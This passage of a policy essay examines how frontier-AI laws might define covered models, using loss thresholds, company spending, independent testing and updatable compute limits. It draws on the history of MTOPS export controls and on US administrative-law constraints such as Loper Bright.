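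Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. Even honest developers can get figures that are not comparable, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, so only the second falls below a threshold of 0.70. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

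OpenAI employees answered that the difference was easy to adjust for, and they seem to be right, since both models in the example score 0.20 when measured per character. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. In a reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely make a model's perplexity worse while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thought loss was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that a developer could easily worsen its score on a known set of text. A regulator could keep the text secret, as the NSA does with its tests.

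The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Both concerns are stronger against a limit that stops development than against a definition that only leads to testing, because a company has less reason to avoid a test than a ban.

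Kaplan's evidence against using loss alone is convincing. But Pachocki had asked for "perplexity and other measurements", so they disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two relate more directly to the reasons for worrying about frontier models, but they are much harder to write into a definition that a company could apply before training.

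### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that lawmakers should regulate the largest AI developers as companies. Whether the rules apply to a company could depend on how much it spends on AI research and development. Many of the relevant risks depend on practices across the whole company, such as how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release.

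If the trigger were $1 billion a year, a company above it would have the same duties whether its newest model took 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26, so it could not avoid them by stopping just short of a compute threshold. It would also know from its budget that it was covered, well before it trained anything. SB 53's revenue test only partly achieves this, because it applies only to companies that the compute threshold already covers.

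A company-based trigger would cover too many companies if it counted spending on every kind of AI. A carmaker, for example, could spend $1 billion on self-driving software without ever building a general-purpose model. Counting only spending on general-purpose AI would easily reduce this problem. The trigger could also miss a small company that trains a very capable model cheaply, for example by distilling a larger one. Covering that case requires a separate rule for models, such as the European Commission's power to designate them. If the threshold were a fixed dollar amount, more ordinary companies would reach it as prices and AI budgets rose.

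Companies near the threshold would have a reason to call research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced the same difficulty in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define which uses of compute improve AI capabilities so that governments or companies could limit them. They wanted a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their activities, and on which reasonable experts would mostly agree. They observed that counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements, but they excluded some work, partly so that companies could use their remaining compute for safety.

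Those exclusions matter for a limit, because companies could continue any work it left out, but they matter much less for a trigger that only identifies which companies have duties. A regulator could count all the compute a company uses for general-purpose AI, including its safety work, without stopping any of that work. This would remove most of the arguments about how work is labeled.

### Models that nobody understands yet

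*Legal Considerations* also lists "epistemic elements", criteria that depend on what people know about a model. Since developers cannot reliably predict what a frontier model will be able to do, a law could cover each new model until outside experts had studied it, or a very similar model, for long enough.

European law already uses a cut-off date to regulate some foods. A food is "novel" if people in the EU did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, and a company needs authorisation before selling a novel food. But how long a product has been in use is an unreliable guide to how well it is understood. An AI law with a cut-off date could repeat the mistake of the old European chemical rules by applying lighter rules to popular models that few outsiders had examined.

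A better measure would be how much independent testing a model had undergone. Developers would then benefit from letting outsiders study their models, because better understanding would end their duties sooner. Nobody would have to update a threshold, since each new kind of model would start out untested and therefore be covered. But someone would have to judge whether a model is really new, and the developer, who knows most about it, would have a strong incentive to describe it as a small improvement on the last one.

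Understanding a model doesn't make it safe. Testers might learn within a month that a model was very good at attacking power grids, and it would be absurd for the legal duties attached to it to end because that danger was now understood. The law would need a second category for known dangers, probably based on capability tests. Unfamiliarity is therefore a better basis for requiring tests than for deciding what should happen after them.

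### Supercomputers and the threshold that wore out

American officials have already tried to keep a computing threshold up to date. In the 1990s, export controls on powerful computers used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure engineers calculated from a machine's design. From 1996, a company generally needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. Officials raised the limit to 12,300 in 1999, 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in about six years.

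They had to do this because ordinary computers kept catching up. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough for the government to restrict as a weapon. Each increase lifted restrictions on machines that any business could buy. In 1997 Congress had slowed the process by requiring a 180-day wait before some changes took effect, and it later cut the wait to 60 days. If computing performance doubles every 18 months, it grows by about 26 per cent in 180 days. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls by more than half in the same time.

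Raising the limit did not stop a country from buying many cheap computers below the limit and linking them into a system well above it. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective for this reason and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. In 2006 the Department of Commerce replaced MTOPS with a measure that weighted different kinds of processor differently.

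So officials could update the number quickly, sometimes twice in a year, but the measure still stopped identifying what they wanted to control. The comparison with AI is not exact, because export controls restricted sales while most frontier AI laws require reports and safety plans. But linking cheap computers let buyers get the same performance from uncontrolled parts, much as distillation and better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. An agency that can change only the number will eventually have the same problem, so it also needs the power to change the measure.

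### Legal limits on updating

*Legal Considerations* suggested that the US Congress write a general definition and that an agency add the technical details and revise them. Agencies usually have more technical expertise and can change a rule more easily than Congress can change a statute. But an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the important ones and explain its final choice, and opponents can then sue. The process often takes more than a year, and Biden's Department of Commerce never finished its reporting rule.

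The Supreme Court made updating a definition riskier in June 2024 with its decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they can still consider the agency's views.

Suppose Congress regulates "the most capable AI models" without defining them, and an agency decides that the phrase covers every model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under *Chevron*, the agency would probably have won a lawsuit if its reading was reasonable. Now a judge could find that the threshold covers too many ordinary models for the agency's reading to be the best one. A judge could also reject any later threshold the agency set.

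Congress can avoid much of this risk by drafting the statute carefully. The court recognised in *Loper Bright* that a statute may expressly give an agency the power to define a term. If Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to set a threshold and revise it every year, judges would mainly ask whether the secretary had stayed within that power and given good reasons. The statute should also mention measures other than compute, because a power to revise "the compute threshold" would probably not let the secretary replace it with a capability test.

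The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle, because it requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Extending heavy duties from five companies to several hundred might well count as such a decision, but releasing companies from their duties would be less likely to. Companies also have more money to sue over new burdens, and a clearer right to do so, than the public has to sue over lost protection. Litigation is therefore likely to make agencies more willing to narrow a definition than to widen it.

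The White House's framework avoids most of these problems because it is voluntary, but a later president could withdraw it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. A statute could make some updates automatic, as American tax law does when it adjusts income brackets for inflation every year. Congress could write the formula for a relative threshold into law and require an agency only to publish the result. That would avoid a new rule each year, but Congress would still have to change the law if compute stopped being a useful measure.
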